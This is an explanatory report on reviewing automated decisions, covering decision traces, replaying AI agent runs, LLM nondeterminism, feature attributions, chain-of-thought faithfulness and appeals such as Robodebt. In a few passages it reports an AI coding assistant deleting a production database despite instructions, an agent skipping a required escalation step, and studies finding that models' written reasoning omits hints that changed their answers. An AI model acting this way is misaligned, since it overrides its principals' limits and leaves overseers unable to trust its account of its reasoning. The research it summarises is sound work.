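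Solozobov also applied the method to public reports of an incident in July 2025, when an AI coding assistant on the Replit platform deleted a production database despite instructions not to. This reconstruction also scored 42.9%, because the reports made the deletion clear but not the policy or the permission.

These percentages are a poor guide to choosing a vendor, and he does not offer them as one. He classified the results alone, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. He used one worked example per format, written to demonstrate his own software, with placeholders instead of production data. A missing policy may therefore mean only that the example left it out, and real traces could be better or worse. The result for reasoning also partly reflects his method, which treats a model's internal deliberation as opaque in every vendor's format. The pilot still gives a reason to doubt that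 having a trace is enough, since a trace can record an action in full and omit the authority for it. A larger study, with 20 to 50 real traces per format and two people classifying them, would show how common that is.

### When several organisations hold the evidence

The benefits office has to explain the suspension, but the supplier holds the old model and knows how much the address counted. Piernot and Jankov say this is common in the EU, where the law increasingly specifies which organisation must explain a decision, but that organisation often lacks the evidence.

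The SCHUFA case shows how long such a gap can last. A bank refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from the credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case pointed out that if only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the bank would be unable to explain it. The CJEU (2023), the EU's Court of Justice, closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision, more than five years after OQ complained to the data-protection authority.

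The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch finds the Court's reasoning thin, partly because both the score and the refusal now seem to be decisions. A reviewer can therefore ask for evidence about each. SCHUFA can explain how it calculated the score, but only the bank can show what cut-off it applied and whether its staff looked at the application.

Employers who buy recruitment software face a similar problem. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes that these employers are legally liable for discriminatory filtering but often cannot see the training data or the model. Regulators depend largely on documents and audit reports, so they may not notice if these are inaccurate.

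The difficulty grows with the number of suppliers. Organisations can see little beyond the companies they have contracts with, a limit that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the "accountability horizon", after work by Cobbe and others. If the benefits office's supplier rents its model from another company, the office may not know whom to ask. Even complete records from each company might not reveal the fault, because some risks arise only when components interact, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out. Suppose the office stores flat numbers in a separate field and the supplier's model reads only the street address. Each log would look correct on its own, and the reviewer would find the error only by comparing them.

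Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented incident in which an AI financial adviser steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm that uses the adviser can collect its prompts, logs and tool calls. The company that built the model can trace the behaviour to corrupted training examples. A regulator starts with only the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over, and the model has changed by the time it investigates. They therefore want a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model version and settings that produced it. The benefits office has no such link, which is why its table lists "version 4" as only partly found. They also propose a workflow for each kind of investigator, but nobody has yet tested these workflows across a body of real investigations.

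The AI Act's logging duties cover only the logs each company controls, as datenschutz-notizen notes, so retention law will not bring the records together. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests joining them by having companies in a supply chain share identifiers and a common event format. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests leaving each organisation's log where it is, connecting the logs through a shared identity system, and having every participant sign its part so that later changes can be detected. Either method would have spared the reviewer from relying on one log that happened to contain both numbers, but only if every organisation in the chain had adopted it before the decision.

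For a decision already taken, the reviewer has to write to each organisation separately and ask for the score, the inputs received, the model version and any changes since. Each letter should give the request number and the time in UTC. If the supplier refuses, the table should state who refused, when and on what ground. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling established that, where the GDPR right to an explanation applies, a claim of trade secrecy does not automatically justify a refusal.

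## Running the decision again

To replay the decision to suspend the housing payment, the reviewer would give version 4 of the supplier's model the inputs it received on 3 March, compare the new score with the threshold of 0.80, and check whether the software again proposed a suspension. If the score was again 0.82, that would be good evidence that the office's records of the inputs, model version and threshold were right. The reviewer could then correct only the address and run the model again to find out whether the suspension depended on the office's mistake.

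A replay cannot show that the inputs were true or that the rule was lawful. A matching output also does not give the reason for the decision, which has to be worked out separately.

### What a replay needs

Besides the inputs, a replay needs the versions of the model and the rules, the threshold, the settings, and the responses from any other system the software consulted. For a language-model agent, *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) adds the prompt, the tool definitions, the stopping rule and the code that extracts a decision from the generated text. It also recommends recording the settings that actually reached the provider. In the paper's experiments, the logs for Anthropic's models showed a temperature (a setting for randomness) of zero, but the requests had omitted the setting, so the provider's default applied.

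Tool responses cause the most trouble. Suppose a purchasing agent checks a budget before it recommends an order. Pang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DNative-Twin*, describe three ways to handle that check in a replay:

- Reusing the recorded response tests whether the rest of the process behaves as before, given what the agent saw at the time.
- Calling a read-only copy of the budget system tests how the process behaves with the data now in the copy.
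- A stub, which returns a chosen result or failure, tests what the process would do if, say, the budget system timed out.

For an appeal, the recorded response is usually the right choice. But the agent may make a request in the replay that it didn't make originally, in which case no recorded response exists. The simplest policy is to stop the replay there and report the new request. The replay also has to run in isolation so that it doesn't place a second order.

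### Three possible results

A replay can return the same output by the same path, the same output by another path, or a different output. The path is the series of steps between input and output, such as the rules an engine evaluated or the tools an agent called.

Rule engines and fixed scoring formulas normally follow the same path every time, so one matching replay is usually enough. A mismatch suggests part of the record is wrong or missing. An optimiser that stops at a time limit may return a different plan on a faster machine. Agents tend to vary most, because the model chooses each step.

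Khatchadourian measured how much they vary. He used 50 invented compliance alerts, which an agent had to dismiss, investigate or escalate, and 50 invented data errors, which it had to fix, quarantine or escalate. His records cover 2,957 runs and 12 combinations of model and task. For each combination he counted the share of cases in which every run agreed. These are five of the twelve:

| Model and task | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same tools in the same order |
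|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4, data errors (25 cases) | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, compliance | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

More runs give more chances to disagree, so rows with different numbers of runs are not comparable. If a model returns one label 90% of the time and another 10%, three runs will all agree in 73% of cases and eight runs in 43%.

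On the compliance alerts, Sonnet 4 always used the same tools and varied only the order or number of calls, which may be harmless. On the data errors, the tools it used changed between runs in 44% of cases. In three compliance cases, GPT-OSS called the same tools in the same order every time but still reached different decisions.

Case DQ-001, a record with a negative trade price, shows why the path to a decision can matter. In all three runs, Sonnet 4's recorded decision was to quarantine the record. In the first run it read the details of the error, looked up earlier fixes twice, checked reference data and called a tool that simulated escalation to a person. In the other two it looked up earlier fixes three times and never called the escalation tool. If the firm's rules required a person to see such records, two of the three runs broke those rules, and a reviewer who compared only the decisions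 would have missed it.

The agreement on quarantine is also weaker evidence than it looks. When Khatchadourian's software could not find a valid decision in the model's text, it recorded "quarantine" by default for this task, and the logs do not distinguish these defaults from real decisions. The logs also don't consistently record what the agent sent to each tool or what the tool returned.

Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* (2026) recorded those details for two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. On average, 94–95% of runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45–52% followed the most common path when the comparison included the tools' inputs and results as well as their names. In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs but used a different search term in the first. That search found nothing, while the other two found an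 entry about 50 earlier cases.

He also deleted the same tool calls from the record of every run, and agreement stayed perfect because all the records were wrong in the same way. A check for required tool names caught half of the damaged records. Comparison with a second log, which the software wrote as each tool finished, caught them all. Agreement also doesn't prove that a decision is correct. One model returned "investigate" all three times for a discrepancy of 2,000 cents, although the rule required escalation at 1,000 cents or more.

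A replay that produces a different output is harder to interpret. If several replays match one another but not the original, the most likely cause is a wrong input, version or setting. If the replays differ from one another, the process itself varies, so a single mismatch with the original is only weak evidence of such an error.

### When a different path matters

Pang and colleagues compare two runs of a purchasing agent that both return APPROVE. In one, the agent reads a current alert about the supplier, applies the valid policy, gets a successful response from the budget system and sends its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the other, the alert is out of date, the budget check times out and an informal override produces the approval.

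To tell such runs apart, they define when a reviewer can reconstruct a decision. Starting from the act that commits the organisation, such as the manager's approval, the record must lead back to at least one item of every required kind. In the minimal version these are the object of the decision, the evidence, a rule or other piece of knowledge, an agent or tool call, an authorised actor and a grant of authority. The record must also show the outcome or mark it as pending, and the path must satisfy every constraint, for example that the policy was in force at the time. In symbols:

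Recon(T, a) = 1 ⇔ [∀Rⱼ ∃v ∈ Anc(a): type(v) ∈ Rⱼ] ∧ OutcomeCovered(T, a) = 1 ∧ [∀c ∈ C(a): c(T) = 1]

Here T is the recorded path, a is the committing act, each Rⱼ is a group of acceptable types for one requirement, Anc(a) is everything in the record that leads to a, and C(a) is the set of constraints.

The last condition is stricter than a reviewer needs. A fully documented decision that relied on an expired policy would fail it, even though a reviewer could easily reconstruct that decision and would find the fault by doing so.

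The paper's names for what can go wrong are more useful. A *capture failure* means that the record lacks something it should contain. A *mechanism failure* means that the recorded path broke a constraint. A *divergence* means that two otherwise valid paths differ, such as an original and its replay. In the second purchasing run, leaving the informal override out of the record would be a capture failure, while a recorded override that the policy forbids would be a mechanism failure.

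Pang and colleagues then tested how much information software needs to judge a divergence. They took 30 real cases from a public log of travel permits and injected changes to make 300 instances. In 180 the change was harmless, in 30 it affected something the rules required, and in 90 the right answer was "unresolved", because the evidence did not support a verdict. The software's recall, meaning the share of those 90 that it recognised, depended on what it could see:

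| Information available | Unresolved cases recognised | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded path only | 0 of 90 | 0 |
| Path and tool state | 60 of 90 | 0.667 |
| Path, tool state and verification results | 90 of 90 | 1.0 |

The perfect score shows only that the software could use the right information when it had it. The researchers injected both the faults and the verification results, and none of the 300 instances was in the most serious class. The score of zero is more useful in practice. With only the recorded path, the software classed all 90 unresolved cases as harmless. A record that omits the tool's state doesn't show that a budget check timed out, so comparing paths reveals nothing wrong.

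### Why replays fail

The inputs have often been overwritten, and the model may no longer be available. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4, the model behind DQ-001, on 15 June 2026, so nobody can rerun that case on the company's own platforms. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice, and requests to a retired model return an error. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models. It scheduled GPT-5's shutdown for 11 December 2026, 16 months after the model's release in August 2025, and some appeals take longer than that.

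When a call to a retired model returns an error, the reviewer at least knows that the model is gone. Databricks, which sells access to other companies' models, was scheduled to start automatically redirecting calls from Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 19 November 2026. After that date, a replay of a Gemini 3.6 Flash decision through Databricks would run normally but on the wrong model, so the reviewer should check the provider's retirement list before trusting the output.

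Random sampling is another cause. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of one), and the software usually picks among them at random. With the temperature setting at zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Some services also accept a *seed*, a number meant to fix the random choices, but Microsoft promises only its best effort, and OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes the results as "(mostly) deterministic". These controls may not remain available. The version of Anthropic's interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature.

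Even at a temperature of zero, the same request can produce different text. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A result therefore depends slightly on how busy the service was, which the customer's own records will not show.

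An AI laboratory asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A tiny numerical difference had changed the model's choice between two close options, and all the text after that choice could change too. An automated decision can vary between runs in the same way when two answers are almost equally probable.

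### Making language models repeatable

Thinking Machines fixed this by rewriting the small programs that do the arithmetic, called *kernels*, so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then matched. In a speed test, the work took 42 to 55 seconds with the new kernels, up from 26. Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer repeatable modes, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) credits Thinking Machines' work as the basis of SGLang's mode.

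Speed remains the main obstacle. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request needing repeatable output cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%, and suggests that this may be why repeatable modes are used mostly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method, which keeps most of the fast kernels but processes each prompt alone and then pads the batch to a fixed size while the model generates text. Throughput was 15–324% higher than with the rewritten kernels. The method guarantees repeatable output only on the same hardware, software and number format, so an organisation that replaces its servers could be unable to replay old decisions exactly.

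The existing repeatable modes are also less reliable than their names suggest. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict test, in which the model's raw score for every possible token must match to the last bit when the model, configuration, prompt and initial random state are the same. The tests varied the batch size, the way the server split the prompt and its reuse of earlier results. Most of the repeatable modes passed on a Llama model, but all four combinations tested on a Gemma model failed in every category. The paper's own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it is slower than the ordinary modes. A mismatch in the last bit often leaves the text unchanged, so the risk to an actual decision is lower than these failures suggest.

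All this helps a reviewer only if the organisation was running a repeatable engine when it made the decision. Rerunning a decision made before then on such an engine gives the same answer every time, but not necessarily the answer the original server gave. It is better to replay such a decision many times under the original conditions and report the share of replays that reach each outcome. If 19 of 20 replays refuse the claim, the recorded refusal is what one would expect, whereas 11 of 20 would suggest that the outcome was close to chance.

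### When a replay is impossible

The reviewer of the housing payment cannot recompute the score without version 4 of the supplier's model, but can still rerun the rest of the decision. The reviewer can enter the recorded score of 0.82, apply the threshold of 0.80 and confirm that the office's software would propose a suspension.

A reviewer may also be able to answer the question from the surviving record, without a rerun. The log of DQ-001 shows that two runs contain no escalation call. If a rule required escalation and a second log confirms that no call is missing from the first, the reviewer can find a breach even though the model is no longer available.

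The effect of the right address is much harder to establish, because version 5 cannot substitute for version 4. A reviewer can ask the supplier whether it can still run version 4, since a model may still exist after it is withdrawn from public use. Anthropic has committed to preserving its retired models, though it does not currently offer public access to them. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

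If the supplier refuses or has deleted the model, the review should record the effect of the address as unknown. The office can still make a new decision with the correct address, which may restore the claimant's payments.

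## Stating the reasons for an output

Reviewers find the reasons for an output in four ways: from the rules that fired, feature attributions, counterfactuals, or the text a language model writes about its own reasoning. These methods are not interchangeable; an accurate attribution, for example, does not show a refused applicant what would have led to approval.

### Rules that fired

The engine's trace for the refused benefits claim gives the actual ground of refusal, that savings of 17,000 exceeded a limit of 16,000. An engine may stop at the first rule that refuses a claim, though, so the trace may omit other grounds, such as a missed deadline. The reviewer can check whether another rule would also refuse the claim by replaying it with savings of 15,000.

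A rule may also fire on a score, which only moves the question back a step. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores below 380 on this formula:

Score = 300 + 2 × income (in thousands) − 3 × card use (% of limit) + 10 × years of credit history

An applicant with an income of 40,000, card use of 60% and two years of history scores 300 + 80 − 180 + 20 = 220. "Score below 380" is the true reason for refusing her, but she can't tell from it what lowered her score.

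Software can also infer rules for a model that contains none. A method called Anchors searches for conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same decision in similar cases. For this applicant it might return "card use of at least 60% and no more than two years of history", since the formula refuses everyone who fits that description and earns less than 120,000. This describes the formula's behaviour correctly, but the lender never applied such a rule, so a refusal letter should not say that it did.

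### Feature attributions

For a formula like this one, each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference applicant's value. Her income contributes 2 × (40 − 60) = −40 against someone who earns 60,000. The result depends heavily on the choice of reference:

| Reference (income, card use, history) | Reference score | Income | Card use | History |
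|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (60, 30%, 8 years) | 410 | −40 | −90 | −60 |
| Borderline approved applicant (50, 50%, 13 years) | 380 | −20 | −30 | −110 |
| Another borderline approved applicant (65, 20%, 1 year) | 380 | −50 | −120 | +10 |
| All inputs at zero | 300 | +80 | −180 | +20 |

Every row is arithmetically correct and adds up to the gap between her score and the reference score. But the main reason for her low score is card use in the first row and short credit history in the second. The third row uses an all-zero reference, which makes her two years of credit history look like a slight advantage. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns against this common choice because zero can be an arbitrary value.

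The same thing happens with more realistic models. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of her revolving credit. The delinquency contributed most to her low score when they compared her with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but her revolving credit use contributed most when they compared her with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like hers. US credit rules allow lenders to choose reasons by comparing an applicant with people who narrowly passed or with all applicants, so two lenders could give her different reasons and both comply.

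A decision record therefore has to include the reference point's actual values, or the exact method of choosing a comparison group. The second and third rows show that "borderline approved applicant" is not specific enough. The organisation should also make this choice before any dispute, because afterwards it can pick the reference that gives the most convenient reason. Bordt and Finck (2022) regard this kind of ambiguity as a fundamental problem wherever the parties' interests conflict, and conclude that after-the-fact explanations cannot deliver the transparency the law is meant to secure.

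Attribution is harder when inputs interact. Suppose the lender deducts another 30 points if card use is above 50% *and* history is under three years, which lowers the applicant's score to 190. If the inputs change one at a time from the average applicant's values to hers, whichever of these two changes second triggers the whole deduction. The *Shapley value*, the basis of the widely used SHAP method, averages an input's contribution over every possible order. Card use and history are therefore each assigned 15 of the 30 points, and the contributions become −40, −105 and −75.

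This calculation has several versions. One fills in missing inputs according to how they usually occur together, so it can give credit to an input the model never uses if that input is correlated with one it does use. A lender that took its reasons from this version could tell an applicant that she was refused because of a factor the model did not use. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on data with known answers and found that none was best throughout. The reviewer should therefore ask which method, version and reference produced the numbers.

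### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual* is the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the outcome. The applicant needs 160 more points. If she could change only one input, she would need an income of 120,000, card use of 6% or 18 years of credit history. A reviewer with a working copy of the model can confirm each of these with one replay, which makes counterfactuals easier to check than attributions.

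Which change is smallest depends on the units, however. Suppose all three inputs can change. If the software measures history in years, the nearest approved case has about 14 more years of history and almost the same income and card use. If it measures history in months, the nearest approved case has an income of about 63,000, card use of 25% and less than a year of extra history. The lender's policy is the same either way. The record should therefore state how the software measured distance and which inputs it was allowed to change.

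*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a counterfactual need not reflect how the model works and can show people how to game the system. A counterfactual also does not guarantee later approval, since the lender may change the formula before the applicant pays down her card.

A counterfactual is mainly useful in a review for testing a disputed fact. If the applicant proves that her card use was 30%, her score rises to 310 and the lender would still have refused her. If she also proves that the lender overlooked an old account and her history is nine years, her score reaches exactly 380 and she should have been approved. The EU's Court of Justice suggested providing this kind of information in *Dun & Bradstreet*, and Langenbucher also thinks counterfactuals might suit that ruling, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*.

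### What a language model writes about its reasoning

Many language models write out steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) identifies two ways this text can fail as the statement of reasons it appears to be. It can include things that played no part in the answer, and it can omit things that did.

Researchers usually test for omissions by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint pointing to one answer, and look at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. If the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, it has left out something that affected the result. Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

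In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the design on 12 models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. They also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 53.9% of the hints that appealed to their tendency to agree with the user. In another experiment that Young describes, on 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

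These percentages depend partly on how acknowledgment is classified. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The tests also used exam questions, not insurance claims. But the differences between models are much larger than 12.9 points, so a reviewer cannot assume that a result for one model holds for another.

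In Young's study, a keyword search found the acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the information, though a final answer might omit it because it is short. Either way, an organisation that stores only the final answer loses most of the acknowledgments. Often it can't store the original reasoning, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show customers a summary instead.

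Written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found this, and another in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes simple ways to test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning. Researchers can ask for the answer without any reasoning, replace the reasoning with meaningless filler, or insert an error into it. If the answer never changes, the reasoning probably had little effect on it.

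*Position* (2026) describes a more direct way to test a particular reason, in which the reviewer changes the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose the health insurer's agent refused a scan, writing that the patient had not tried physiotherapy. The reviewer adds six weeks of physiotherapy to a copy of the file, then runs the original and the altered copy 20 times each. If the agent refuses about as often in both sets, the missing physiotherapy probably did not cause the refusal. If refusals become rare, the stated reason did matter, although the agent may have left out others.

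### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that even an accurate explanation is weak evidence against a decision. It considers an applicant who learns that asking for a larger loan would have *raised* her estimated chance of repaying. This seems absurd, so she concludes that the model is faulty and the refusal should be overturned.

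Her explanation comes from LIME, a method that tries many small variations of her application, records the model's estimates and fits a simple linear formula to them. Even if her intuition is correct and the formula fits closely, the paper proves only that the model gives a wrong probability for some application near hers, so the refusal may still be right. For example, if the lender requires an 80% chance of repayment and the model estimates hers at 50% when it is really 60%, the model is inaccurate but the lender's policy still requires a refusal. The paper proves similar limits for counterfactuals and Anchors. None of its proofs covers Shapley values, though it presents its main conclusion as likely to hold for other explanation methods too.

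Three other kinds of evidence, in its view, can justify reversing a decision:

- an input was wrong, and the correct value changes the outcome;
- relevant evidence outside the model's inputs changes the outcome, such as dated drafts from a student whom software has accused of cheating;
- equally good models disagree about the case.

In the disagreement test, a split among models shows that the case is close and deserves a person's attention, but it does not show that the applicant should win. If a lender trains 100 models in equally defensible ways and 30 approve the applicant while 70 refuse her, at least 30 of them must be wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. That does not mean her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is correct, the 30 approving models are the ones in error.

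*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further, saying that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself. This is true of LIME but not always of SHAP, which can calculate exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees. Even an exact attribution doesn't show that the model is unbiased. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that an explanation is still faithful to a model when it correctly reveals the model's bias.

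Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, answer earlier critics of these methods by arguing that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's process. They cite a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the software marked the areas that had influenced its output. They also cite evidence that explanations help people predict how an output will change when the inputs do. They add that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to match how the experts reached their judgments. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* similarly argues that "I forgot to press the clutch" is a genuine explanation of why a car stalled, even though it leaves out nearly all the mechanics.

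The comparison with human experts is less helpful in a legal review, because courts distrust human rationalisations too. The rest of the defence is sound but supports a different use, since an explanation can help a radiologist look in the right place without proving that a past diagnosis was wrong. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes using these methods to suggest hypotheses for people to test, which is the role that suits a reviewer best. If an attribution shows that a claimant's address added heavily to her fraud score, the reviewer should check the address. If a letter then proves the address was wrong, the finding rests on that letter, not on the attribution.

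### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Operators often see an explanation before they confirm a decision, in the hope that it will help them notice mistakes. Experiments give mixed results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), 125 people each saw eight difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. The rates below are calculated from the paper's published precision and recall.

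| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The paper concludes that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but its figures don't clearly support this. People who saw the written reasoning judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw both sides. Each group saw only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 53% and 47% could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that none of the explanations made people good at spotting errors, since people accepted roughly half the wrong answers whichever explanation they saw.

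How much an explanation helps people depends heavily on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 27 people solved visual puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Then seeing an explanation raised their confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. In a separate study of 80 people answering questions from a US law-school admission test, those who saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right, against 48.5% for those who saw only its answer. Those who saw the explanation still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

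Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the effort of doing the task themselves and the ease of accepting the answer. On this account, an explanation reduces *over-reliance*, the share of wrong suggestions that people accept, only when it makes checking much easier than redoing the task.

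They tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 participants. A simulated AI picked one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route ran through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest mazes, which were 50-by-50 grids, it reduced over-reliance because checking a route for walls is much easier than solving a maze of that size. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to read and when correct answers paid more.

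*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) similarly argues that explanations help only so far as they let a person verify the answer, and adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification. This fits the mazes better than the law-school questions. The expert-written explanations for the law-school questions should also have been easy to follow, but people who read them got only 55.5% right, so ease of checking is probably not the only factor.

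An attribution alone may not help an operator. A credit analyst who sees only "Card use: −90" can't tell whether it is wrong. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites a study in which people who saw LIME or SHAP explanations were less accurate than those who saw only the raw data. A more useful screen would show "card use 60%, from the statement of 3 March" and link to the statement. Links alone may not be enough, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that few people inspect the evidence behind an AI's answer. An analyst who does open the statement can find a wrong figure in seconds, but can't use it to find a wrong weight in the formula.

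## Reviewing benefit, tax and immigration decisions

Someone who disputes a benefit, tax or immigration decision can usually take it through several stages, starting in the office that made it and ending in court. The public body holds most of the evidence throughout, so the result often depends on which side a missing document counts against. In Australia it counted against benefit recipients, while the Dutch authorities eventually accepted the word of parents whose letters they could not find.

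### The stages of a review

The claimant whose housing payment the office suspended would normally start with an internal reconsideration, in which an official looks at the decision again and may accept new evidence, such as her letter about the move. If that fails, she can appeal to an independent tribunal. She can also ask an ombudsman to investigate how the office treated her, including why it took seven weeks to enter her new address. A court usually considers only whether the decision was lawful, and sends an unlawful one back for a new decision.

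The names and order of these stages vary by country, but the duties to produce documents are broadly as follows.

| Stage | What the public body produces | What can happen if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reconsideration | Its own file, for its own official | The official asks the claimant for evidence or decides without it |
| Tribunal (UK benefit appeals) | The decision, any reasons, and all relevant documents it holds | The tribunal orders production, or decides on the claimant's evidence |
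| Ombudsman | The files the ombudsman asks for | The ombudsman criticises the record-keeping and recommends a remedy |
| Court (Canadian immigration cases) | A numbered record of the decision, reasons, relevant documents and any transcript | The court sets the decision aside, or finds that the missing material was irrelevant |

The last row follows Rule 17 of the Government of Canada's *Federal Courts Citizenship, Immigration and Refugee Protection Rules* (2021). That rule covers only documents in the tribunal's "possession or control", so it excludes anything the tribunal has already deleted.

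Public bodies also face deadlines. A Dutch body has six weeks to decide an internal objection, or 12 if it consults an advisory committee, and can extend either period once by six weeks. These limits appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the Dutch lower house. If the body is late, the objector can ask a court to order a decision by a fixed date.

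*Challenges in Reviewing Automated Decision-Making in UK Administrative Justice* (Alshehri, 2025), a University of York doctoral thesis based on documents about the practice of UK review bodies, identifies three ways automation makes these stages harder. Reviewers can't see how a system reached its result. There are gaps in regulation, including uncertainty about who is responsible and how to obtain redress. Reviewers also have gaps in their expertise. Alshehri looks to the EU, Australia, Canada and the United States for remedies. Because the thesis draws on documents, it can show what kinds of difficulty arise but not how often each one changes the result of an appeal.

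### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of benefits. It began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran under several names until late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency responsible. The agency compared the income people had reported with data from the tax office. If nobody explained a difference, it calculated a debt using averaged tax-office income.

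Spreading annual income evenly across the year could produce false debts because entitlement depended on income in each fortnight. For example, a student might earn A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then stop work, claim a benefit for the other 16 and correctly report no income during that time. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight of her claim. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, the calculation produces a debt of A$200 × 16 = A$3,200, although she owes nothing.

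Irregular work was common among the people affected by Robodebt. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme explains on the tax-policy site Austaxpolicy that income averaging assumed stable earnings through the year. That was unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but only "relatively seldom", according to a commission finding reported in LSJ, a magazine for lawyers. Robodebt made a yearly average the sole basis for some debts. The commission's summary concludes that averaging, as Robodebt used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

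A recipient who disagreed had to disprove the debt, often with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the power to demand the same documents from others. Recipients had no such power and the fewest records, yet the reconstruction was in effect left to them. The scheme covered payments back to the financial year 2010–11, so someone who received a letter at the end of 2016 might have needed payslips more than five years old, possibly from an employer that had since closed.

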